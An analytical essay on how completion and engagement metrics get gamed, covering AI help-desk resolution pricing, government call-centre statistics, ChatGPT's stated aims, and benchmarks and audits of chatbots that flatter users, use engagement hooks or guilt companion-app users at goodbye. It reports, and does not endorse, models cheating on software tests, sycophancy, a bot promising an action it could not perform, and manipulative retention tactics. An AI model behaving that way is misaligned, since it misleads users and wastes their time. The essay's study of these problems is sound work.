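People who supply content adapt to what a feed rewards. In 2019, Facebook found that administrators outside America, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a large share of the most popular American pages and groups based on identity, such as those for African Americans or Christians. They mainly copied posts that had already received a lot of engagement, and the copies reliably ranked well.

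The problem also appeared in the lists of its 20 most-viewed links and posts that Facebook published in 2021 and 2022. Between 60% and 80% of those posts failed basic checks, for example because the account was anonymous or the content was copied. A cap on each post's engagement would reduce the reward for a single hugely popular post, but it would do little about someone who copies a moderately popular post across hundreds of their own pages.

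Users can also exploit the controls meant to protect them. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on Twitter users who reported or hid posts to benefit their own accounts or promote a topic. Besides capping these signals, some platforms have explored giving each user a trust score to help identify coordinated groups and decide whether to demote a post or send it to a human reviewer. A cap on the total weight of reports limits the damage a large group can do, but a post with 10,000 genuine complaints may then be penalised no more than one with 500.

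Surveys are harder to manipulate because the platform chooses at random whom to ask, so a producer can't send supporters to answer them. But the software that predicts everyone else's answers often uses engagement as an input, so faking engagement may still raise the prediction. Platforms can reduce this risk by checking the predictions for popular posts against new survey answers.

Some platforms look for engagement from people who differ from one another. A 2020 Facebook study found that comments appealing to a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality than those appealing to one side. Twitter used the same principle to choose which user-written corrections to display under posts. A group of like-minded accounts can easily supply a thousand likes, but it would have to imitate people on the other side to pass this test.

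Staff can shape the survey measure too. Workshop participants said a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers support a demotion it already wants. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. If so, the survey was not independent evidence that users wanted the demotion, though the demotion may still have been justified.

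## Completion targets in customer service and public services

Someone who contacts a help desk usually wants one problem fixed, so a help desk has a clearer finishing point than a feed. Many organisations judge their help desks by task success, the share of chats or calls that end with the problem solved, and some AI vendors now base their prices on it. But the organisation or its supplier usually decides what counts as solved, and a customer who gave up can look the same in the records as one who got help. Search companies have the same difficulty interpreting users who leave without clicking.

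### What AI vendors count as resolved

Intercom, a customer support software company, charges $0.99 for each conversation its AI agent, Fin, resolves. According to Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or if the customer leaves without asking for more help and Intercom assumes that it did. A conversation that a frustrated customer abandons therefore also counts as resolved, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to staff.

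The rules do exclude some false successes. Intercom doesn't charge when Fin only replies to a greeting, or when the customer ignores its clarifying question. It charges at most once per conversation, so it earns nothing extra if Fin prolongs one. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom cancels the charge, even in a later billing period. If the customer starts a new chat instead, the first charge stands and Intercom can charge again for the second chat.

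A business can have Fin collect information before it passes a customer to staff. If the customer asks for a person but gives up when faced with these questions, Intercom counts the conversation as resolved and charges for it. This rule is harder to defend, and it seems to conflict with a statement on the same page that asking for a human prevents a charge.

Staff corrections don't necessarily cancel a charge either. *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, a 2025 complaint by bosbeest on Intercom's forum, describes staff who saw Fin give wrong answers and corrected them before customers could ask for a person. According to the complaint, Intercom still billed for those conversations. Intercom's current rules are consistent with this, because they allow the charge if Fin has answered and the customer hasn't asked for further help.

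Zendesk, a rival, waits 72 hours and then has a language model read the conversation and judge whether the request was resolved. Under price tiers introduced in May 2026, conversations that fail this check don't count against the buyer's allowance. Under Zendesk's earlier rule, an AI checked whether the bot's reply was relevant, which is a weaker test because a relevant reply can still be wrong.

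In April 2026, HubSpot switched from charging $1.00 per conversation to $0.50 per resolved conversation. *HubSpot Breeze AI Pricing Explained*, an article by its competitor My AskAI, quotes HubSpot's definition of a resolved conversation as one where the agent gave support and there was no handover to a human for 72 hours. A conversation would also count as resolved if the customer silently gave up. Fisher (2026), in *HubSpot Joins the Outcome-Based Pricing Revolution*, reports that Salesforce and Amazon's cloud business have also moved towards pricing based on results.

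Charging for resolutions is still better than charging for every conversation, which pays the vendor as much for an obvious failure as for a success. HubSpot says its agent resolves 65% of conversations. At that rate, 100 conversations that used to cost $100 now cost $32.50. The vendor earns nothing when a customer visibly fails to get help, but it still gets paid when the failure is silent.

### A higher resolution rate with fewer problems solved

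Suppose a shop receives 1,000 support chats a month. A bot answers first, and customers can press a button to reach staff. The shop then hides the button behind a menu, so more people give up.

| | Visible button | Hidden button |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who leave after the bot's answer | 400 | 700 |
| Problems the bot solved | 360 | 380 |
| Customers who reach staff | 600 | 300 |
| Problems staff solved | 540 | 270 |
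| Resolution rate | 40% | 70% |
| Total problems solved | 900 | 650 |
| Bill at $0.99 per resolution | $396 | $693 |

The resolution rate rises by 30 percentage points while 250 fewer customers get their problems solved. The shop pays the vendor $297 more, but its staff handle 300 fewer chats, so it saves money if each chat would have cost more than 99 cents to handle. Both companies can therefore gain while customers are worse off, at least until those customers shop elsewhere. This means the buyer's wish to avoid paying for false resolutions is a weaker safeguard than it first appears.

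Better detection of false resolutions would not fully solve this. Even if the vendor counted only problems the bot had solved, the rate would still rise from 36% to 38%, because a few customers who can't find the button eventually get an answer from the bot. The shop would see the loss only if it counted everyone who needed help, including the people its staff would have served.

A company can also raise the rate by changing the denominator. In mid-2026, Intercom stopped counting conversations that Fin had no opportunity to answer. Sher's *Update to Fin performance metrics* gives an invented example in which Fin resolves 250 of 1,000 conversations. Fin is active in 750 of them but has a chance to answer only 500, so its resolution rate rises from 33% to 50% with the same 250 resolutions. Intercom announced the effect in advance and kept a separate "automation rate", which stays at 25% in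 the example.

The new definition is reasonable for judging the quality of Fin's answers, but using it as a target rewards a business for sending hard topics straight to staff. If the business in Intercom's example sent another 100 conversations straight to staff, 10 of which Fin would have resolved, the resolution rate would rise to 60% and the automation rate would fall to 24%. Customers with hard problems might be better off, so a falling automation rate isn't necessarily bad.

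### Do silent customers have their answer?

Public figures on false resolutions are scarce. In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (evidueMaker, 2026), a forum user considering building an audit product asked whether anyone had compared Fin's resolutions with later emails and phone calls. Nobody supplied a rate. One user, whose company has about 2,000 conversations a month, had done a few audits and typically found only a handful of false resolutions. In most of these, the user thought Fin had given a good answer that the customer ignored or disliked. This is some evidence that the problem can be small, although the company was judging its own service.

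Another reply pointed out that a customer may leave happy because the bot promised a refund, whether or not the refund went through. Zendesk's language model evaluates the text of the conversation, so it could count the request as resolved even if the refund was never made. To find out, the business has to check its payment records.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, where one of the researchers works. In August 2024, the company gave 302 of the 647 customer service workers in the study an AI agent for standard problems. The workers supervised the agent and could take over from it. On those problems, chats became 16.8% shorter and ratings fell by 0.41 on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back about the same issue within seven days did not change significantly.

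The AI agent finished 35% of its 11,069 chats without a human taking over. Customers rated these chats 0.86 points lower than similar ones handled by people, but didn't come back more often. The researchers think customers disliked how the AI communicated rather than what it achieved. That is plausible, but only 17% of all chats in the experiment received a rating, and some dissatisfied customers may have given up instead of returning.

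A bot's false resolutions need to be compared with those of human staff, who can also close a case without solving it. People handled most chats in the experiment, and 43% of all chats led to another contact about the same issue. If the chats that the AI finished alone had the same repeat rate, about 1,670 of the 3,874 customers would have come back, and the AI's 35% completion rate would fall to 20%.

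The experiment also suggests that delaying access to staff makes service worse, and a vendor that gets paid only if it avoids a handover has a reason to delay one. When software called in a worker because a customer had become frustrated, the chat took 40.8% longer than a comparable chat handled by a person, and repeat contacts were 6 percentage points more common. When workers stepped in on their own judgement, usually earlier, repeat contacts were 3.2 points less common, though the evidence for that fall is weak. These comparisons used matched chats, not randomly assigned ones, so the frustrated customers may have had harder problems.

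Measures of automation can also miss changes that customers notice. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that helps people with overdue loans. Its best version raised a customer survey score by 40 percentage points, while its self-service rate and return rate improved only slightly. A company that tracked only the self-service rate would have had little reason to prefer that version. The agent's survey score was still 23.6 points below that of expert human staff.

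### Public services that leave out people who give up

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, has a similar problem with live chats with human staff. Staff can close a chat with the code "resolved or deflected", which covers both solving the taxpayer's problem and referring them elsewhere in the IRS. *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, counted 290,181 such chats in 2023 and 2024, 46% of the total.

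That total includes 136,838 people who left before reaching anyone. The IRS omits them from its analysis of performance, which would raise the rate to 58%. Abandoned chats roughly tripled between 2023 and 2024, so the omission would also hide this deterioration. Even these figures are unreliable, because some staff selected several codes for one chat or none at all, and the records showed one employee handling 603 chats at once, although the system allows three. The IRS made the service permanent in 2025 without assessing whether it worked.

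The Social Security Administration, which runs US state pensions and disability benefits, had accurate data but a flattering definition. Its published "average speed of answer" counts callers who accept an initial offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. SSA OIG's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by its inspector general, also reported how long people really waited:

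| Measure | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published average speed of answer | 30 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Average wait on hold without a callback | 100 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Average wait for a callback | 152 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Calls abandoned in the queue | 3.4 million | 911,000 |

The September figures imply that around 37% of these callers stayed on hold, since 37% of 19 minutes is about 7 minutes. Averaging their waits with the callback times gives about 46 minutes. Waiting for a callback is less unpleasant than listening to hold music, so counting each minute equally would overstate the burden, but counting callback waits as zero clearly understates it. The waits in the first three rows exclude the 25 million calls that ended without service in the 2025 financial year.

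The Social Security Administration's press release *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025) emphasised that the audit had confirmed the agency's figures. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren had accused the agency's head of lying about waits, and noted that the agency had used "wait time" and "average speed of answer" interchangeably. Both sides had a point, because the calculations matched the agency's definition but most people would not understand that definition from the word "wait".

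The improvement was also real. Every figure in the table fell sharply, and the agency served 65% more callers than in the previous year. Reducing the average speed of answer had been one of its goals, so performance improved both on the target and on measures that were harder to game. The auditors credited a new phone system and changes in staffing. About 1,000 employees a day moved from local offices to the phones, and the auditors did not check whether service in those offices suffered.

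### Targets with a threshold

The IRS long judged its phone service by its "level of service", roughly the share of calls to its main lines that staff answered. The measure left out calls to other lines, calls routed to automated responses and callers who hung up before joining a queue. In the 2025 filing season it was 87%, although employees answered only 32% of all calls, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Taxpayer Advocate Releases Fiscal Year 2026 Objectives Report to Congress*. The 32% figure understates how many callers got help, because automated answers helped some of the others.

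To reach its 85% target in 2024, the IRS put extra staff on its main lines. They spent 1.1 million hours, or 29% of their time, waiting for calls while other priority work suffered, according to a summary of a taxpayer advocate's report by the blog Don't Mess With Taxes. Some idle time is necessary, since callers get quick answers only if somebody is free. But National Taxpayers Union's *Grading the IRS* cites an advisory council's finding that main-line staff sat idle while specialised calls went unanswered. Staffing the specialised lines did not help the IRS meet its headline target.

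Thresholds can also apply to individual cases. England's health service has a target for emergency departments to admit, transfer or discharge patients within four hours of arrival. If a department is judged only by the share of patients who leave in time, cutting 20 minutes from a stay of four hours and ten minutes improves its result, but cutting two hours from an eight-hour stay does not.

If departures bunched just before four hours, that would suggest staff are responding to the target, but it would not show whether patients benefit. A patient who leaves after three hours and 55 minutes may have avoided hours in a corridor, or may have moved to a ward before the doctors had finished. To find out whether the target helps patients, researchers need to estimate how deaths, return visits and total waits would have differed without it.

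A proficiency cut-off in a US school creates a similar incentive. If the pass mark is 60, raising one pupil's score from 57 to 61 adds a pass, while raising another's from 20 to 50 does not. Teachers with limited time then have a reason to concentrate on pupils near the pass mark. A school could reduce this incentive by also reporting average improvement, which would credit the second pupil with 30 points and the first with 4. The cut-off can still be useful if pupils need a basic level of skill and the school had previously neglected those just below it.

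### Checking whether the need was met

Counting repeat contacts within a set period makes it harder to benefit from closing cases too early, provided the count includes new conversations from the same customer. Osmundsen (2026), in *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*, asked Intercom to report how many people start a new conversation soon after a supposed resolution. Intercom marked the request as released in June. A business would still have to add phone calls and emails from other systems, and separate new problems from old ones. The figure also leaves out customers who give up and never make contact again.

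Surveys can reach some of them, but many organisations survey the wrong people. At Social Security, 87% of callers who answered a post-call survey said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact. Callers who dealt only with automation did not get this survey, even though automation was handling nearly 2.9 million calls a month. The agency collected feedback about automated service through its website instead.

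Even a survey sent to everybody can give a distorted result if the people the bot helped are more likely to answer. In the shop with the hidden button, the bot helped 380 of the 700 people who left, or 54%. If 30% of those it helped and 10% of the others answer a survey, the replies show a success rate of 78%. A small random sample with persistent follow-up would be more useful than a large survey that few disappointed customers answer.

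An outside audit avoids relying on the people who closed the cases. The Treasury's inspector general listened to 200 recorded IRS calls and found that 26% of callers had not received good service, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *About a quarter of callers to two IRS lines got poor service*. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, which is precise enough to catch a large gap between reported and actual performance, but not to decide small bonuses for individual workers.

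The IRS has begun replacing its level of service measure with a broader response rate, which it planned to introduce by October 2026. It described the new measure as the share of inquiries resolved, but the calculation adds answered calls and chats to closed paper cases. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, which represents taxpayers within the IRS, objected in *MSP #3* that the measure must also establish whether taxpayers' issues were resolved. Otherwise, the IRS would count more kinds of contact but still treat an answered inquiry as a resolved one.

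### From staff to trained models

The lesson about incentives applies fairly well to trained models as well as staff. If a false completion counts as much as a real one and takes less work, managers, vendors and training programs can all raise their scores through false completions. Some models have done this by cheating on software tests. But paying a vendor per resolution does not by itself train a bot to produce false resolutions. It affects the vendor first, which may then change the bot's instructions, how easy it is to reach staff, or what counts as success. The bot learns directly from the measure only if the vendor also uses it in training.

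Staff know what their work is for and sometimes act against a target. The employees in bosbeest's complaint corrected Fin's mistakes even though Intercom still charged for the conversation. Staff can also become discouraged. At Alibaba, workers who took over from the AI put less effort into helping customers who were already frustrated, perhaps because they saw little chance of a good outcome. A model's failures have to be explained differently, so observations about morale or professional pride are little help in predicting what training will produce.

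A bad habit in a trained model can affect every customer with a similar request, rather than only the customers one employee serves. However, a model is also easier to check than an employee. Before release, a company can run thousands of test conversations with known problems, including some in which the customer politely gives up and some in which the refund system fails, and count how often the model claims success when the problem remains. The company would need to keep checking after release, because real customers would still behave in ways the tests missed.

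## Chat assistants: stated aims and measured behaviour

A general-purpose assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT gets a much wider range of requests than a help desk. One user wants a fact, another wants a working program and another wants company, so no single definition of "resolved" covers them all. OpenAI has published several statements about what it counts as success. Researchers have tested how its models and their rivals behave, but many of the tests measure friendliness rather than attempts to prolong a conversation.

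### OpenAI's stated aims

The main statement of aims is OpenAI's August 2025 blog post, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign it worked. It also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as evidence that ChatGPT is useful.

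Whether people leave with their task done is a measure of task success, so it is bounded. Return visits can keep increasing after people's needs are met. Each person counts at most once a day, but the total can rise until they use ChatGPT every day, however few needs they have. Bing's sessions per user could also rise without more needs being met, but people's need for web search is fairly constant. There is no obvious similar limit on the use of an assistant that also offers advice and company.

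Suppose someone has four questions a month. One assistant answers each in a single visit, so the user succeeds on every visit and is active on four days. Another answers equally well but ends each answer by suggesting a related task for the next day, and the user always accepts. That user also succeeds on every visit but is active on eight days. The extra tasks may have been worth doing, but neither the success rate nor the number of active days shows whether they were.

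OpenAI argues that its goals match its users' goals, because people who get real help will subscribe for the long term. This is the retention argument, which fails if people return out of habit. However, flat subscriptions give the company some reason to keep conversations short, because an extra message from a subscriber uses computing power that OpenAI pays for and brings in no extra money that month.

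OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, contains a related commitment under the heading "No other objectives". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes it as an intention to optimise responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Because this rules out only "non-beneficial" time, OpenAI could train a model to hold longer conversations and still keep the commitment, provided it believed that the extra time helped people. The Spec also covers the model rather than the whole product, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow it.

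### Advertising and growth

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements below ChatGPT's answers for some American adults. Its advertising principles include the sentence "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and put users' trust above revenue. The blogger Reece (2026) doubted that this would last, because a company that makes money from ads finds it hard not to optimise for more of them.

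Advertisers can pay for each view or each valid click, according to an OpenAI help page. Either way, more answers create more places to show ads, so revenue can grow with use even if nobody at the company sets a target for time spent. During its ad test, OpenAI let free-tier users opt out of ads in exchange for fewer free messages a day, but this lower limit doesn't depend on whether a user has had enough.

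The incentive to prolong a conversation may still be small. The Next Web's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* describes a leaked sales document in which StackAdapt, an advertising firm, offered ads for as little as $15 per thousand views, a quarter of the launch price. Suppose ChatGPT ends 1,000 answers with an offer of further help, users accept one offer in ten, and one in five of the extra answers carries an ad. The offers lead to 100 more answers and 20 more ad views, worth 30 cents. Ignoring any share that StackAdapt keeps, they are profitable only if an extra answer costs less than 0.3 cents to produce. At the launch price, the break-even cost would be 1.2 cents.

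The Next Web notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier called advertising a "last resort". That is a reason to treat the current principles as policies that the company can change.

OpenAI puts more weight on growth in its messages to investors and business customers. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, chief financial officer Sarah Friar (2026) reported record numbers of daily and weekly users. She added that usage becomes "deeper and more persistent" as AI turns from a novelty into a habit, and that this strengthens the company's finances. The post shows that OpenAI counts habitual use as a commercial success, but it describes results rather than internal targets, so it doesn't show that managers have to increase daily use.

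Friar proposed a measure closer to task success in OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), published in July. She advises businesses to define what "done" means for a piece of work and then calculate:

cost per successful task = full cost of the work / number of tasks that met the required standard

The full cost includes staff time for checking and corrections. Suppose a business gives 100 contracts to each of two models. The first costs $20 to run and needs $280 of staff time, and 75 of its contracts meet the standard, so each success costs $4. The second costs five times as much to run, at $100, but needs only $140 of staff time. It is the better buy because 96 of its contracts meet the standard, at $2.50 each.

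Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* points out that OpenAI's models are among the most expensive, so the company also benefits if customers make that comparison and look at outcomes instead of prices. The proposal is still sensible, and letting the customer define "done" avoids the main weakness of Intercom's charges, which is that the vendor defines it. But the proposal is advice to businesses about their spending, not evidence that OpenAI uses the same measure to train ChatGPT or decide which changes to launch.

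### The over-agreeable update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT too agreeable. It sometimes told people what sounded nice instead of what would help them. OpenAI withdrew the update and changed how it uses feedback. It also said it was improving its measures of long-term usefulness so that it would not rely only on whether people liked an answer at the time.

User approval is already a bounded measure, because a user can do no more than fully approve of an answer, but flattery can still win full approval. A company can therefore ignore time spent and still train an assistant that serves people badly. OpenAI's brief account in August gives no details of how feedback had affected the model, so it is weak evidence about the exact cause.

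When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed older models, many users objected. Altman wrote that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technology, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. He called the sudden removal a mistake because users had come to depend on the old models in their work. Data on return visits would not have helped OpenAI much in deciding what to do, because someone who relies on a good tool and someone who is emotionally dependent on a chatbot may both come back every day.

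### Tests of friendship and companionship

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts written to provoke manipulative behaviour. One of its six categories is "user retention", which, despite the name, measures whether a chatbot tries to create a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what it is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o graded one answer to each prompt.

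The graders found this behaviour in 77% of answers on average, with rates ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Meta's Llama 3 70B. Rates also varied widely within companies, from 41% to 84% across Anthropic's four models and from 65% to 95% across OpenAI's four. Kran and colleagues suggest that models from the same company behave alike, perhaps because of the company's values, but that does not hold well for this category.

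DarkBench is poor evidence about conversation length. It counts a chatbot as retaining the user if it claims to be their friend, even if it then says goodbye, but may not count one that adds an unwanted offer to every answer. Its prompts were also deliberately provocative, and all the models it tested are now old.

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), in *INTIMA*, came closer to measuring prolongation. They used 53 Reddit posts about emotionally important experiences with AI companions to define 31 kinds of behaviour. Three AI models then wrote 368 prompts showing each kind. In one, a user tells the chatbot that it is the only one who truly understands them. The benchmark counts a reply as a retention strategy if it keeps the interaction going beyond the user's need for information, for example with follow-up questions.

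Kaffee and colleagues tested Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4. All four gave replies that reinforced companionship much more often than replies that set boundaries. The retention measure is hard to interpret, though, because many of the prompts don't ask for information. When a user expressed feeling understood, Gemma asked whether there was anything they would like to talk about. That goes beyond an informational need, but a kind person might ask it too.

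The original evaluation also relied on a single AI judge. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reused its measures with three judges, who rated each behaviour as low, medium or high. The three judges all disagreed in about 1.6% of cases, compared with the 22% expected if they had chosen at random. This suggests the judges understood the categories in similar ways, but they could still share a mistaken view of what a lonely person needs.

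HumaneBench, released in 2025 by the group Building Humane Technology, includes respect for users' attention among its eight principles. It tested 15 models on 800 scenarios, according to Built In. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the responses, according to All Global News' *AI Benchmark*. Each model answered under three conditions: its default settings, instructions to protect users' well-being, and instructions to disregard it.

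Nearly all the models tested failed to respect users' attention even by default, according to BambooHR. ForkLog reports that they encouraged people to keep chatting after hours of conversation. When told to disregard humane principles, 10 of the 15 models became harmful, but GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did not. All Global News reports that Grok 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest score in the test, −0.94, on attention and transparency, but doesn't specify which instructions they had received. The default result is more relevant here because it shows that a chatbot can encourage longer use without being told to.

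### Engagement hooks in current models

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these benchmarks, tested 26 models, including several current ones, with 969 opening messages. Of these, 322 came directly from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and AI models produced the rest by rewriting other WildChat messages. Each message came with one or more checks for unwanted behaviour, such as flattery, pretending to have feelings or using an "engagement hook". A hook is any tactic that extends the conversation, encourages a return visit or fosters emotional dependence beyond what the user asked for.

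The researchers also tested 15 of these models, and one other, on 229 longer conversations, in which each check counted as violated if any of the model's replies violated it. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the replies. The models released in September 2026 had these results:

| Model | Checks violated in reply to opening message | Checks violated in longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 13.8% | 20.1% |
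| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% | 42.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.6% | 47.3% |

These figures combine nine kinds of behaviour, and hooks account for only 16% of the opening checks. On hooks alone, Grok 4.7 had the lowest rate of all 26 models, more than 50 percentage points below the worst. Only 19 months earlier, Grok 3 had the highest overall rate, at 67.3%, so an older model's result is a poor guide to its successor's. The opening messages had been public since May, so a company could have trained on them. But Grok 4.7 also did best on the longer conversations, which the researchers have not released.

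The researchers selected messages that had already led ChatGPT or one of three older models to produce a hook, so these percentages don't estimate how often ordinary users encounter one. They also restricted the benchmark to casual conversation, so it largely excludes offers of more help after a factual answer or finished code.

The judgements about hooks are less reliable than most of the others. Claude Opus 4.6 found hooks in 49.3% of the replies it checked for them, while GPT-5.4 found them in 79.3% of the same replies. The lower figure is more credible because, in a small comparison with human annotators, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with them 33 times out of 40 and GPT-5.4 only 23 times. Two people judging the same replies agreed on 19 out of 20, so the definition seems clear enough for people to apply. The verdict on hooks also changed in 14 of 36 comparisons when the researchers paraphrased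 two messages.

Hooks made up a larger share of the checks in the longer conversations (26%), which gives some support to the idea that they appear more as a conversation continues. Letting the model reason for longer before it replied made little difference. Claude Opus 4.6 used hooks in 36.3% of relevant replies without extra reasoning and 34.1% with the largest reasoning budget.

Huang and colleagues link these behaviours to serious harm, citing *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit which alleges that ChatGPT contributed to a teenager's suicide. According to the complaint, he first used it for homework and later confided in it. The researchers acknowledge that these are allegations rather than court findings. Lawyers involved in such cases helped develop their list of unwanted behaviours. The benchmark measures what models write and does not track whether hooks harm users.

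There is much less evidence about closing offers in ordinary tasks. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) compared a general assistant with one instructed to act as a seller, across five purchasing scenarios. The general assistant proposed a concrete next step in two scenarios, and the seller did so in all five. In one reply, the seller offered to ship a cable, although it had no tool for doing so.

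The difference comes from three scenarios that changed in the same direction. If the instructions had no effect, three changes would all go the same way 25% of the time, so the result could easily be luck. It still suggests a problem for the larger benchmarks. Huang and colleagues tested models without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives its assistant). If such instructions can alter closing offers, the finished product may behave differently from the model tested.

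### When a follow-up question helps

A doctor asks how long a fever has lasted to help diagnose it, not to prolong the appointment. Some benchmarks reward assistants for such questions. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), which tests assistants on simulated users, scores health conversations by how well the assistant's questions cover what it needs to ask. Another benchmark, however, could count the same questions as a retention strategy.

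A question is worth asking if its expected benefit to the user exceeds the time it takes. Suppose an assistant asks about a fever, and there is a 20% chance that the answer changes the advice and saves the user 10 minutes. The expected saving is 120 seconds, far more than the 15 seconds spent typing the answer. Suppose instead that an assistant has listed train times and offers to put them in a table. If 5% of users want the table and the offer saves each of them 20 seconds, the average saving is 1 second, so the offer isn't worth making if it takes 3 seconds to read.

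The offer at the end of a reply would look better if the user didn't know the assistant could do something valuable, such as finding a cheaper fare. Its position therefore doesn't show whether it is a hook. Nor does the user's acceptance, because people also accept things they later consider a waste of time.

Counting messages is an especially poor test of whether an assistant helped. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 conversations that included a request for help with a purchase. The user wrote at least twice in 23 of them, but sent a further message about the same purchase in only 18. Counting all 23 would overstate relevant follow-up by 28%. In the other 49 conversations, the user may have bought something, given up or found the answer, but the records don't include the outcome.

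A company could test whether closing offers help users or just prolong conversations by randomly removing the offers from some conversations and leaving everything else the same. It would then check independently whether users got what they needed, count how many came back with the same problem, and ask a sample of users the next day whether the extra exchanges had been worth their time.

Suppose conversations with closing offers average 6 messages and solve 82% of problems, while those without them average 4.5 messages and solve 81%. Across 1,000 conversations, the offers add 1,500 messages and solve 10 more problems, or one for every 150 extra messages. That gain would not justify the extra messages for most everyday questions, though it might for medical ones. If removing the offers did not change the share of problems solved, the extra messages would only have prolonged the conversations,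 unless people had valued them for some other reason.

Detecting a difference of one percentage point would take roughly 24,000 conversations in each group, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. A large AI company could collect these quickly. An outside researcher would find it much harder, and would also have to recruit people with real problems. PersonaChatBench instead uses simulated users, and keeps the task and opening message the same while the users' later messages vary. This costs less, and for coding tasks the benchmark can run tests on the finished program. But a simulated user loses no time by continuing a conversation, so its willingness to continue reveals little about people.

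An assistant can also limit how many questions it asks. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes an agent that helps people reflect on their careers. Its instructions are to ask one or two follow-up questions on each topic, then ask for a summary, and then give a fixed ending. This suits an activity with a known list of topics. A general assistant could use a similar limit only after working out what the user wants to cover.

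### What outsiders can verify

Researchers can test what an assistant writes, and users can see its advertisements and message limits, but neither group can see the reward used in training or the measures the company uses to decide which changes to launch. The assistant's behaviour is only weak evidence of either. A model might end every answer with an offer of more help because people who rated its answers liked such offers, even if nobody had rewarded longer conversations. A company might also remove the offers for style and still choose between versions by how often people return.

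*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports part of OpenAI's own testing of its models, using 596 short prompts that cover 225 requirements of the Model Spec. With GPT-5 Thinking grading the answers, GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87% and GPT-5 Thinking itself in 89%. Each requirement has fewer than three prompts on average, so the overall rate is a poor guide to compliance with any one of them. The prompts also describe short, simple exchanges, whereas the worry that assistants prolong conversations is about long ones.

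OpenAI describes "No other objectives" as a commitment about the company's intentions, and includes it among the commitments that go beyond directly measurable behaviour. Checking it would require access to the company's internal records, so testing with more prompts would not be enough.

*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, proposes regular independent audits of AI advertising systems and a strict separation between the staff who optimise ads and those who work on the model's behaviour. An audit limited to advertising would miss a model trained to increase return visits for the sake of subscriptions. A wider audit could examine past launch decisions on changes that helped people finish their tasks but made them return less often. If OpenAI had launched most of those changes, that would be good evidence that it puts task success first, whereas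 rejecting most of them would show that return visits were the real objective, whatever the company had published.

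## Companion apps: audits and experiments on prolonged conversation

People often open companion apps, such as Replika and Character.ai, just to talk to an artificial friend, partner or fictional character, so no answer or finished program shows that the app has done its job. But some users say goodbye, and any conversation after that is probably more than they had planned. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) therefore used goodbyes to study how apps prolong use. Benchmarks of general assistants mostly record what models write, but this study also measured what people did next.

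### How apps reply to a goodbye

The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched for 60 parting expressions and found at least one in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness app. Conversations with more messages were more likely to include a goodbye, and the share exceeded 50% among some of the longest. A goodbye is therefore a useful signal, although most conversations end without one.

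For the audit, GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion and then sending a standard goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each of six apps and judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. The phrase "real farewells" in the paper's abstract is a little misleading, because the users were simulated.

PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 26.5%, Chai 13.5% and Flourish 0%. The paper's average of 37.4% excludes Flourish; with it, the average would be 31.2%. The abstract of an earlier version gave 43%, and the current discussion section still refers to "nearly half".

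The researchers sorted the 374 manipulative replies into six tactics. The counts below come from the published percentages and total more than 374, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.

| Tactic | What the reply does | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 128 |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 79 |
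| Pressure to respond | Demands an answer or explanation | 74 |
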